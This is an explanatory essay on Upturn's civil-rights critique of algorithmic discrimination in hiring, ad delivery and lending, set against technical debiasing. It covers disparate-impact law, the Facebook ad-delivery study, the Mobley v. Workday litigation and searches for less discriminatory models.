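# Upturn's civil-rights approach to algorithmic discrimination, compared with technical fairness fixes

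## Upturn, Aaron Rieke and the discrimination law behind their argument

Upturn is a nonprofit organization in Washington, D.C., that studies how governments and companies use technology to make decisions about people. Much of its work concerns algorithmic discrimination, the unequal treatment or unequal results that can follow when software helps decide who sees a job advertisement, gets an interview or receives a loan. Computer scientists have a well-developed response called debiasing, in which they measure a model's disparities between groups and then change the model to reduce them. Upturn's researchers welcomed debiasing but thought it insufficient in some cases, and they wanted it supported by outside scrutiny and law. They also thought regulators should enforce existing rules and update those that no longer fitted the technology.

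Aaron Rieke, a lawyer, co-wrote many of the reports that made this case. He was Upturn's managing director from 2017 to 2022, according to his Upturn staff profile, *Aaron Rieke*. His most frequent co-author was Miranda Bogen. With Upturn's founders, David Robinson and Harlan Yu, he published *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* (2014), an early survey of the subject. *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* (2018), written with Bogen and Robinson, dealt with how outsiders can examine such systems. *Help Wanted* (December 10, 2018), written with Bogen, examined the predictive tools that employers use at each stage of hiring and concluded that bias will arise in them unless someone acts to prevent it. *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), written with the computer scientists Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski, Aleksandra Korolova and Alan Mislove, reported that Facebook's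 own choice of audience could skew who saw ads for jobs and housing. *Essential Work* (2021) examined hiring at large employers of hourly workers.

Rieke then returned to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and antitrust agency where he had been a privacy attorney. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya appointed him chief of staff and attorney advisor. Upturn's profile of Rieke still lists him at the FTC, but Bedoya resigned in June 2025, according to Economic Liberties, the advocacy group Bedoya later joined, and Rieke's current position is unclear. Upturn has continued without him. In a later paper listed on *Across the Field*, Upturn's page for this line of research, Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues argue that firms using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory ones. That proposal makes sense only in the context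 of American discrimination law.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal statutes add age and disability. An employer can break the law on these protected characteristics in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a manager discards applications from women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. It is unlawful unless the employer can justify the practice, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Rieke and Bogen observed that people therefore often turn to disparate impact when a predictive tool is at fault.

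Supporters and critics alike trace disparate-impact doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), including the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in its hostile opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because good intentions do not redeem procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" against a group. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court narrowed the doctrine by requiring workers to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity, rather than rely on raw workforce statistics. It also made workers prove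 that the employer's justification was inadequate. In 1991, Congress kept the first requirement, reversed the second, and wrote disparate impact into Title VII.

A case now has three steps, which one example can illustrate. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women take an online assessment, and that 50 of the men and 35 of the women pass. The person bringing the claim must first show a disparity. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, under which a group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The women's pass rate is only 70% of the men's (0.35/0.50). Forty women would have had to pass to reach 80%.

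The rule is only a preliminary check. It ignores sample size, so if five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the result fails the rule over a difference of two people. A hiring process can also fail the rule overall even though each stage satisfies it. If women pass each of two successive stages at 85% of the men's rate, each stage satisfies the rule, but the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which does not. This matters for software because hiring, as Rieke and Bogen describe it, is a funnel of small decisions in which automated tools mostly reject people.

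Once the claimant has shown the disparity and tied it to the assessment, the employer must show that the assessment is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers usually do this with a validation study, for instance one showing that scores correlate with performance at work. Rieke and Bogen objected that a correlation does little to reveal whether a machine-learning model is reproducing bias. Such a model works by finding correlations, and the performance ratings it learns from may themselves be skewed. They wanted regulators to reconsider what "validation" should mean.

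If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The alternative must serve the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity. Suppose a shorter version of the assessment predicts performance just as well, and 45 women pass it instead of 35, with the men's rate unchanged. The ratio rises to 0.90, and the employer has little reason to keep the old version. If the practice is a model, the alternative can be a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), another model that performs about as well. Technical fairness work can therefore support a civil-rights claim, because an engineer's search for a fairer model can produce the evidence the claimant needs.

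### Complaints and supervision

None of these steps happens unless somebody brings a claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, does not typically investigate until an individual complains. It receives more than 88,000 complaints a year, according to Olson and Savage's *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Rieke and Bogen thought this arrangement was badly suited to software. A rejected applicant may not know that a model scored her. If she does, she probably lacks the access to the tool, or the money for expert witnesses, needed to describe its effects, let alone propose a better one. The vendor may claim trade secrecy, and it is unclear whether Title VII covers vendors at all, because many would say they merely supply employers and are not employment agencies.

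Lending is different because federal bank regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervise lenders, inspecting them routinely whether or not anyone has complained. An examiner can ask to see a credit model and the lender's own tests of it, so the borrower does not have to discover the problem first. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a paper by Upturn researchers and outside collaborators, examines how this supervision has shaped the way financial institutions test their models.

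Employment once had partial substitutes. Executive Order 11246 gave federal contractors duties beyond Title VII, overseen by a Labor Department office, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have also had to report each year the number of workers they employ by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. These reports could never show how a screening model affects applicants, but they let the EEOC look for patterns without waiting for a complaint, and the agency used them to set priorities. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the agency's proposal called the data unnecessary for enforcement and its benefits smaller than its burdens. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, added that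 collecting the data may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify.

### The federal retreat

The vote was part of a larger policy change. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which set the goal of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." The EEOC then planned to close, by September 30, 2025, almost all pending charges based only on disparate impact, according to a law firm's note to clients, Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule for schools in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and in August the FTC, Rieke's old agency, gave up bringing disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

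In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For lenders, this may matter more than anything the EEOC has done, because the credit statute has no express disparate-impact provision like the one in Title VII, which no agency can repeal. Much of the doctrine's practical force in lending came from the rule and the examiners who applied it. Examiners can find discrimination that no borrower would notice, but their work depends heavily on what the government of the day tells them to look for. Mortgages are a partial exception because they also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact liability under that act in 2015.

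The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made the legal case for the retreat in an opinion it gave the EEOC on June 9, 2026. The Office argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment by government, not equal results. It says nearly every job qualification affects some groups more than others, so an employer who faces liability for those effects alone has a strong reason to watch the racial results of its decisions and change the decisions because of them. In the Office's view, making decisions because of race is itself discrimination, and the government may not push private employers into doing what it could not do directly.

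The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit. The Office argues that the threat of liability led an employer to act on race even where no real liability existed. *Ricci* could also be read as proof that the law already forbids such overreaction, but the Office's point is serious, and defenders of disparate-impact doctrine have to answer it.

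The Office reads the statute narrowly rather than declaring it void, treating it as a way to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer's justification need only be rational, and ordinary requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an alternative would be equally effective, taking cost into account. The validation rules in the 1978 guidelines are unlawful under the same reading.

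The narrowing is harder to defend than the worry behind it. *Griggs* imposed liability despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, given Duke Power's history of segregation, but the Court did not rest its decision on that. The opinion is also somewhat inconsistent. Under it, even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, but an employer is also liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. A company that debiases its hiring model by switching to an equally accurate one in order to narrow a racial gap therefore seems to be doing something that one part of the opinion condemns and another requires.

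### What still stands, and the states

The opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reminded employers. The statute and the court precedents remain, and workers can still sue. The firm expects the EEOC to respond to disparate-impact complaints by immediately issuing right-to-sue letters, which send workers to court without an investigation. Losing that investigation would hurt claims about software, because private applicants start with almost no evidence, while the EEOC has a broad right to obtain it. The opinion still allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and it does not address disparate impact under the federal age-discrimination law.

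The EEOC has voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, and in October 2026 the White House was reviewing a proposal to withdraw the agency's 1978 hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In 2018 Rieke and Bogen had complained that the EEOC had not updated those guidelines and asked it to consider new regulations for predictive tools, which the withdrawal would not provide.

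Several states have moved the other way. Allen and Timko, in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, count four that have recently written the doctrine, or something close to it, into their own law:

- California, from October 2025, adopts the federal guidelines as state law and lets employers point to their anti-bias testing in their defense.
- New York, from December 2025, provides that a discriminatory effect can establish a violation without any discriminatory motive.
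- New Jersey, from January 2026, also incorporates the guidelines, and a claimant there may win with an alternative that is not equally effective.
- Illinois, from January 2026, prohibits the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, even an unintended one.

The New Jersey rule is almost the opposite of the Justice Department's position. A national employer could use a screening model that federal officials consider clearly lawful and still lose a case over it in New Jersey. California's treatment of testing is closer to what Upturn had in mind, because it gives companies a legal reason to check their own tools for bias.

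The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional, a question Justice Antonin Scalia raised in *Ricci*, but a school case may bring it closer to doing so. On October 19, 2026, the Court agreed to hear a group of parents who say that Montgomery County, Maryland, designed a race-neutral admissions policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans (Balingit, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool. The justices will consider whether plaintiffs who say a neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The decision could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test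 Disfavored By Trump*. If the parents win, employers who choose a hiring model because it narrows a racial gap may face similar suits from applicants who did better under the old model.

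## Upturn's case: discrimination from past data and from optimization

Upturn's researchers argued that software can discriminate even when nobody who builds or uses it intends to. A model that learns from past decisions tends to repeat them. A system optimized for a narrow goal, such as getting the most clicks for an advertiser's money, can also divide people by race or sex, even without training on biased decisions.

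### What a model learns from past hiring

Companies that sell hiring software often promise that it will remove bias, since a program can ignore an applicant's race and sex. Rieke and Bogen did not dismiss the promise, because human recruiters have a poor record on bias, but they thought it dealt only with the prejudice of individual recruiters. Bias also comes from a company's habits and from wider conditions such as segregation and unequal schooling. These affect who gets hired and who gets good reviews, and models learn from records of both.

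Suppose an employer gives a vendor the records of its highest-rated staff, and the vendor trains a model to pick out applicants who resemble them. If managers rewarded ambition in men and punished it in women, the highly rated staff will be disproportionately men, and the model will favor applicants with similar records. Deleting the field for sex does not solve the problem, because other fields can act as proxies, which are not protected characteristics themselves but correlate closely with one. One résumé-screening company found that its model treated being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. Neither makes anyone better at a job, though both are probably more common among white men.

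Another employer wanted workers who would stay longer and found that the best predictor was the distance between home and work, but distance also correlated strongly with race. This example is more troubling than the lacrosse one because an engineer who notices "Jared" can remove it as an accident of the data, whereas distance did predict how long workers stayed. If a rejected applicant sued, the employer could produce the kind of correlation that the 1978 federal guidelines accept as validation. Rieke and Bogen's complaint about validation is therefore central to their argument, because a model can pass the test by using the same pattern that makes it exclusionary.

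Rieke and Bogen divided hiring into four stages (sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection) and found that much of the automated rejection happens early. Mistaken rejections are harder to catch than mistaken recommendations. An interviewer will probably notice a poor candidate the software recommended, but the recruiter may never see the application of a good candidate it rejected, and the employer has no later performance to compare with the prediction.

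A job board can exclude people before they apply. ZipRecruiter, an online job board, lets employers give an applicant a "thumbs up" and then prompts similar jobseekers to apply for the same position. It judges similarity partly by behavior, so two people who have applied for many of the same jobs count as alike. The company says this raises the share of applicants whom employers like from one in six to one in three. Rieke and Bogen suggested that part of the gain comes from hiding the job from people the system ranks as less suitable. A woman who often clicks on management jobs might see fewer of them than a comparable man, because other women with similar histories clicked on junior ones. She would have no rejection to complain about, and it is unclear whether she would count as an applicant under federal record-keeping rules.

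### How Facebook chose who saw an ad

Advertising raises the same problem on a larger scale. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience but seldom has the budget to reach everyone in it. Facebook therefore chooses which people in that audience see the ad, a step known as ad delivery. Each time a space opens on someone's screen, Facebook runs an automatic auction. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid, how well the ad is performing, and how relevant Facebook predicts that person will find it.

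Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether this step could skew an audience that the advertiser had chosen neutrally. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. For many of the tests, they generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers each and uploaded them to Facebook, which matched about 220,000 users on each list. They used separate lists so that their own ads wouldn't bid against each other. They repeated some experiments targeting all American adults on Facebook.

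Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to build an audience of white voters from the Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington media markets and Black voters from markets such as Charlotte and Greensboro. Facebook reports how many people saw an ad in each market, so the researchers could count a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. About 10% of the ads went to people outside the chosen markets, whose race the researchers could not infer.

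The researchers first ran the same ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest, probably because women are more expensive to reach. If rival advertisers will pay 15 cents to reach a woman and 10 cents to reach a man, an advertiser who can bid only 12 cents will reach mostly men. This example involves no prejudiced model, so repairing the training data would not change the result.

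The content of an ad had a much larger effect. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience over 75% male on average, and a cosmetics ad reached one over 90% female, although both had the same budget and neither targeted by sex. When the researchers removed everything but the web link, the audiences were 48% and 40% male. Restoring the text and headline changed little, but restoring the picture brought back almost all of the skew.

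The team tested whether Facebook was just responding to who clicked by swapping the pictures of two running ads after about six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing each ad had reversed, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked. The researchers also made some pictures 98% transparent, so users saw a blank white square but the image data stayed in the file. When these ads were targeted at all American users, the audience was about 60% male for invisible "masculine" pictures and about 45% male for invisible "feminine" ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and predicting who would want them.

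The team then advertised 11 kinds of job, linking each ad to real listings. Each job had five ads with different pictures, and all the ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy. The lumber ads reached people who were over 90% male and over 70% white, while the janitor ads reached people who were over 65% female and over 75% Black. The audience was 85% female for supermarket jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Since every ad faced the same competition from other advertisers, competition alone cannot explain these differences.

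Housing ads showed little skew by sex but a clear one by race. An estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rental ads was white, compared with 49% for ads offering cheap houses for sale. A baseline ad that just linked to Google reached about as high a share of Black users as the luxury rental ads did. An uneven audience alone is therefore not evidence of skew, and Ali and colleagues relied only on differences between ads that ran together.

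Their results apply only to the ads they ran, and other lumber ads might reach a different audience. They could not tell which features of the housing ads caused the difference, and they considered only men and women and only Black and white users. In the job and housing tests, they asked Facebook to seek clicks, and a different goal might have produced different audiences. They also did not claim that every skew is wrong. Showing cosmetics ads mostly to women is unlikely to break the law, but steering job ads away from women might, and the paper left that question open.

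Even so, the study answered an argument Facebook was making at the time. After the Department of Housing and Urban Development sued the company over housing ads, Facebook said the agency had "no evidence" that ad delivery created discrimination. Facebook had also just settled other lawsuits by barring advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. Ali and colleagues pointed out that these limits do not apply to ad delivery. If advertisers have to choose broader audiences, Facebook's own selection of who sees an ad may matter even more. They thought this selection could also weaken Facebook's claim to immunity under Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them.

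They suggested several remedies, including delivering ads at random within the target audience, creating a separate section for job and housing listings, and placing fairness limits on the delivery algorithm. None was simple, since turning off relevance predictions, for instance, would still leave a difference between the price of showing ads to men and to women.

In June 2022 the Justice Department settled a lawsuit against Meta (formerly Facebook) over discriminatory advertising, and Meta agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054. The department described the lawsuit as its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to Kim and Eisler in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026). The 2019 figures predate the settlement, so they do not show how Meta delivers ads now.

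### What outsiders could not see

The Facebook study was possible because the company sells ads to almost anyone and gives buyers data on who saw them. A job applicant has no comparable way to test an employer's software. For Upturn's *Essential Work* (2021), Rieke, Janardan and colleagues applied for entry-level jobs at 15 companies, including Walmart, Amazon, Starbucks and McDonald's, and learned how little an applicant can find out. Between early 2020 and March 2021, they sent each company one application under an author's real name and recorded every screen and the web traffic behind it.

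Five of the companies gave personality tests, and Home Depot's asked whether applicants saw themselves as "sophisticated in art, music, or literature." The researchers doubted that some of the questions had any connection to the work. They could not see how the employers used their answers, including whether software scored them or whether a particular answer led to automatic rejection. They concluded that nobody can fully assess an employer's digital hiring practices from the outside.

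Measuring a disparity requires comparing many applicants, so the study could not do it with one application per company. It is better evidence of how little ordinary applicants can learn. Rieke and colleagues also noticed that employers configure their application software in very different ways, often adding features from other vendors. They warned that such a system has to be judged as each employer has set it up, a point that has since become important in court.

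Upturn's recommendations followed from these limits. Rieke and Bogen wanted employers to disclose which vendors and predictive features they use. They wanted vendors to look for bias in their tools, remove it, explain how, and let independent auditors check. They asked the EEOC for new regulations, a fresh look at validation and, at the very least, a candid report on whether its existing guidance could handle predictive tools. *Essential Work* added that employers should drop tests that do not measure essential skills and tell applicants more about how they are being assessed.

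### Is the law inadequate, or only the evidence?

These recommendations rested on the view that existing law was inadequate. In 2018 Rieke and Bogen called current readings of disparate-impact doctrine "ill-suited" to bias in machine-learning models, and in 2021 Upturn described the legal framework as "woefully insufficient." Kim and Eisler disagree. They think disparate-impact law works better against algorithms than against the human managers it was written for, and that claimants' problem is a lack of information.

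They compare a model with a manager. A manager may judge the same résumé differently before and after lunch, while a model applies the same criteria to everyone. Even a chatbot whose answers vary slightly will show a stable pattern over thousands of résumés. Investigators can also rerun a model with altered inputs, which they cannot do with a manager's past decisions. A manager's choice mixes explicit standards with mood, habit and office culture, which are hard to separate, whereas a model is a single process that turns inputs into outputs.

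A single screening model makes it easier for a claimant to identify a particular practice to challenge, as Title VII requires. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), women suing over pay and promotion could not proceed as a nationwide class because thousands of managers had used their own discretion and no common practice connected their decisions. A single screening model could be such a practice. Alternatives are also easier to test with a model, since an engineer can remove a field or retrain the model and measure what changes.

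Kim and Eisler are not very worried that models are black boxes. They say that people are black boxes too, and that courts developed disparate-impact law to judge decisions by their results. An investigator can run a set of applicants through a model and compare the results by race without understanding how it works. An employer that cannot explain its own model will then have trouble showing that the model is job-related.

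Kim and Eisler attribute the shortage of successful lawsuits to the same lack of access that Rieke and Bogen described in 2018, and add that rejected applicants see only their own results. They therefore propose letting testers submit invented applications, requiring employers to report outcome totals by group, and giving regulators the right to inspect those totals without seeing source code.

They present this plan as an alternative to new law, but its mandatory reports and audit rights would need new legal rules. They model the reporting duty on the annual workforce report that the EEOC has now proposed to abolish.

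The sharper disagreement is about the employer's defense. Kim and Eisler expect employers to struggle to justify an opaque model, while Rieke and Bogen feared that a simple correlation would be enough to justify one. The distance-from-work example supports Upturn's view, because the employer could justify that model without explaining much about it. Kim and Eisler could answer that the claimant may still propose a fairer model. But they concede that correcting a disparity may require a redesign that takes race into account, which the current Supreme Court regards with suspicion.

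Their picture of a fixed, repeatable model is also somewhat idealized. Some of the tools that Rieke and Bogen examined kept learning from recruiters' behavior, so the version that rejected an applicant might no longer exist by the time a lawsuit began. Recruiters also act on the scores, and some may defer to them far more than others. Investigators who test only the model would miss how an employer's settings and staff affect applicants.

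### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important test so far is a case against Workday, whose software many large companies use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer rejected him, once in less than an hour. Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026) that the applicants now suing allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce those employers' biases. This is essentially Upturn's argument about past data. Workday denies the allegation and says its tools assess qualifications.

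The early rulings supported Kim and Eisler's optimism about the law. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer, but the court accepted for the time being that it could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its software, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen explains. Rieke and Bogen had doubted whether Title VII covered vendors at all, and this ruling offers a way to apply it to them. According to Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (2026), however, the ruling covers what Workday's own AI does, not criteria that an employer chose for itself.

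Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that the EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim as a nationwide group. It described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy," the kind of common practice that was missing in *Wal-Mart*. However, the court was judging the allegations in the complaint and declined to apply a stricter standard of evidence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

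Since then the applicants have struggled to get evidence. In June 2026 the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's running record of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The court also refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data because, as Strydom explains, the data belongs to the employers and sits in accounts that Workday is not free to open. The applicants' own lawyers may be partly to blame, since the judge said in January that the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel."

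These gaps now form much of Workday's defense. On November 10, 2026, the company opposed the applicants' request to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability, and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, in which Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the applicants' expert would not give an opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the applicants obtained contains no ages.

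Workday also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants will be rejected or ignored with or without AI. The applicants, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would need the rates at which older and younger applicants passed the screening, and the applicants do not have them.

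The case therefore supports Kim and Eisler's view that lack of information is the main obstacle, but it undermines the distinction they draw between information and law. They treat obstacles such as trade secrecy as secondary. Here, rules about privilege and who controls the data have kept evidence from plaintiffs who already know which software they want to challenge. Workday's secret test results also show why Upturn wanted independent audits as well as internal ones.

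Workday's other main argument is that there is no single practice to judge. It says two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether and how to use them. Upturn made a similar observation about application software in 2021. If the court agrees, a vendor's single model may count as hundreds of separate practices once employers configure it, and the *Wal-Mart* problem will return.

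The legal basis of the age claim is also unsettled. Workday argues that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view, as HR Dive reports. The judge disagreed and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, so the issue could return at the end of the case. In June she had let the applicants' claims under California law proceed.

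No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The judge will hear arguments on both of Workday's November requests on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group bringing age claims, its members would probably have to pursue their claims separately, and few could afford the experts and document requests needed to learn how the software treated them.

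## The case for technical fixes, and how they fare under enforcement

Kim and Eisler point out that investigators can rerun a model but not a manager's past decisions. The best argument for technical fixes is that being able to rerun a model also makes it easier to repair. An engineer can change the model, run it on the same applications, and measure whether the disparity has shrunk. An employer that instead sends its recruiters to anti-bias training will struggle to find out whether the training worked.

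Lending offers some evidence that automation can help. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) cites research by Butler, Mayer and Weston, who found that in places where discrimination is more common, minority borrowers faced barriers to getting car loans but not credit cards. Car loans usually involve meeting someone face to face, while software tends to decide credit card applications. The two markets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But in many of the mortgage lawsuits that Maury and colleagues studied, plaintiffs also blamed human discretion, alleging that banks let loan officers override central underwriting systems.

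### From deleting a field to searching thousands of models

Engineers have several ways to reduce a disparity, and some work much better than others. The weakest is to remove protected characteristics from the model's inputs. This usually fails because other inputs act as proxies for those characteristics, so many lenders also review the remaining inputs. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) cites a former regulator who said that institutions often keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs. Red inputs are banned, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear connection to credit.

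In drop-one analysis, an engineer removes one input, retrains the model, and checks whether the disparity shrinks without much loss of accuracy, then restores that input and tries the next. This works when a single input causes most of the disparity. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the others may carry the same information, so that removing any one changes little. One interviewee called drop-one analysis an "old school method" that no longer works.

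Adversarial debiasing makes fairness part of the training. Engineers train a second model, the adversary, to guess each applicant's group from the first model's scores. They train the first model to predict repayment while making the adversary fail, typically by minimizing

prediction error − α × the adversary's error,

where a larger α puts more weight on hiding the applicant's group. One engineer, whose firm used adversarial networks, said they were "way more impactful" than drop-one analysis. The method needs to know each applicant's group during training, which makes lenders' lawyers nervous.

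The broadest approach is to train many candidate models with different inputs and settings, then choose the fairest of those that are about equally accurate. It relies on model multiplicity, computer scientists' term for the fact that equally accurate models can behave differently. Two models can each be correct for 80% of people but make mistakes about different people, and so approve different shares of men and women. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a model with a disparity almost always has an equally accurate alternative with a smaller one.

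Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tried a simple search for less discriminatory models on Adult, a standard dataset drawn from U.S. census records. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the training data and picked the version with the smallest disparity on separate data. On average, the more versions they trained, the smaller the chosen model's disparity on fresh data. In this case, reducing the disparity did not make the model less useful.

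Laufer and colleagues also show why fairness need not reduce accuracy. Suppose each of two groups has 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Turning away 20 good borrowers from the first group would equalize the rates, and the model would still approve 80% of all good borrowers and no bad ones. Laufer and colleagues score a model by the share of good borrowers it approves minus a weighted share of the bad ones. With equal weights, the equalized model scores 0.8. A more realistic model that approves 75% of good borrowers and 25% of bad ones scores only 0.5, which leaves ample room to remove its disparity without making it less useful.

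That room exists only in principle, because the proof uses a rule that requires knowing in advance who will repay. Laufer and colleagues caution that a usable model with no disparity may be hard to find or may not exist. Their result still undercuts a company's claim that any fairer model must be less accurate, if the company hasn't looked for one.

### How much accuracy to give up

A search often finds a model that is much fairer and very slightly less accurate. The figures below are invented. AUC, a common accuracy score, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above one who defaults, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

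| | AUC | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.79 | 58% | 48% | 0.83 |

Model A fails the four-fifths rule and model B passes it. If 1,000 people from each group apply, switching from A to B means 60 more approvals in the second group and 20 fewer in the first. The switch also lowers AUC by 0.01, or 1.25%. A lender willing to lose 2% would adopt B, but some lenders accept no loss and would keep A. The former regulator called them "0 change" companies.

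Some people who spoke to Black, Bogen and colleagues thought this strictness about small losses in performance was selective. One said modelers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another asked why a firm that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. A difference as small as 0.01 in AUC can also be due to chance if a lender tests its models on only about a thousand loans.

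Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to underwrite loans, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. The monitor then searched for alternatives by trying every possible subset of the model's inputs and adjusting its settings, treating Upstart's performance measure as a range rather than an exact figure to allow for uncertainty. Black, Koepke and colleagues report that the search found models with smaller disparities that performed comparably, even though it explored only part of the development process.

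Whether model B would count as an LDA depends on the court. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would require an equally effective alternative, and on a strict reading B is not equally effective. B could qualify under New Jersey's rule.

### Upturn's verdict on debiasing

In 2018, Rieke and Bogen wrote that vendors' adoption of debiasing should be "encouraged and celebrated," and they expected it to play an important role in hiring technology. Their examples were Pymetrics and HireVue, as the two companies operated then. Pymetrics had an employer's current staff play online games, worked out which traits set the top performers apart, and scored applicants on those traits. It seemed to understand that employers' ideas of a top performer were probably biased, so it tested its models for racial and gender disparities and adjusted them. HireVue scored recorded video interviews. It said it tested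 for disparities by gender, race and age, removed the factors responsible, and retrained the model, much as in drop-one analysis.

Rieke and Bogen objected first that nobody outside the companies could check this work. Pymetrics had published the code of its bias-detection tool but did not let independent auditors examine the models it built for employers. HireVue had shared few details of its method.

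The tests also covered few traits. Rieke and Bogen found no vendor that appeared to test for religion, national origin, disability or sexual orientation, and debiasing methods rarely dealt with combinations of traits. Suppose a model passes 60% of white women and Black men but only 40% of white men and Black women. If the four groups are the same size, men and women pass at the same rate, as do Black and white applicants. Separate tests for race and sex would show no disparity, even though Black women pass much less often than white women.

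Finally, Rieke and Bogen thought that some predictors of success may be so closely tied to protected characteristics that debiasing isn't enough and employers need other remedies. The employer whose best predictor was distance from work had this problem.

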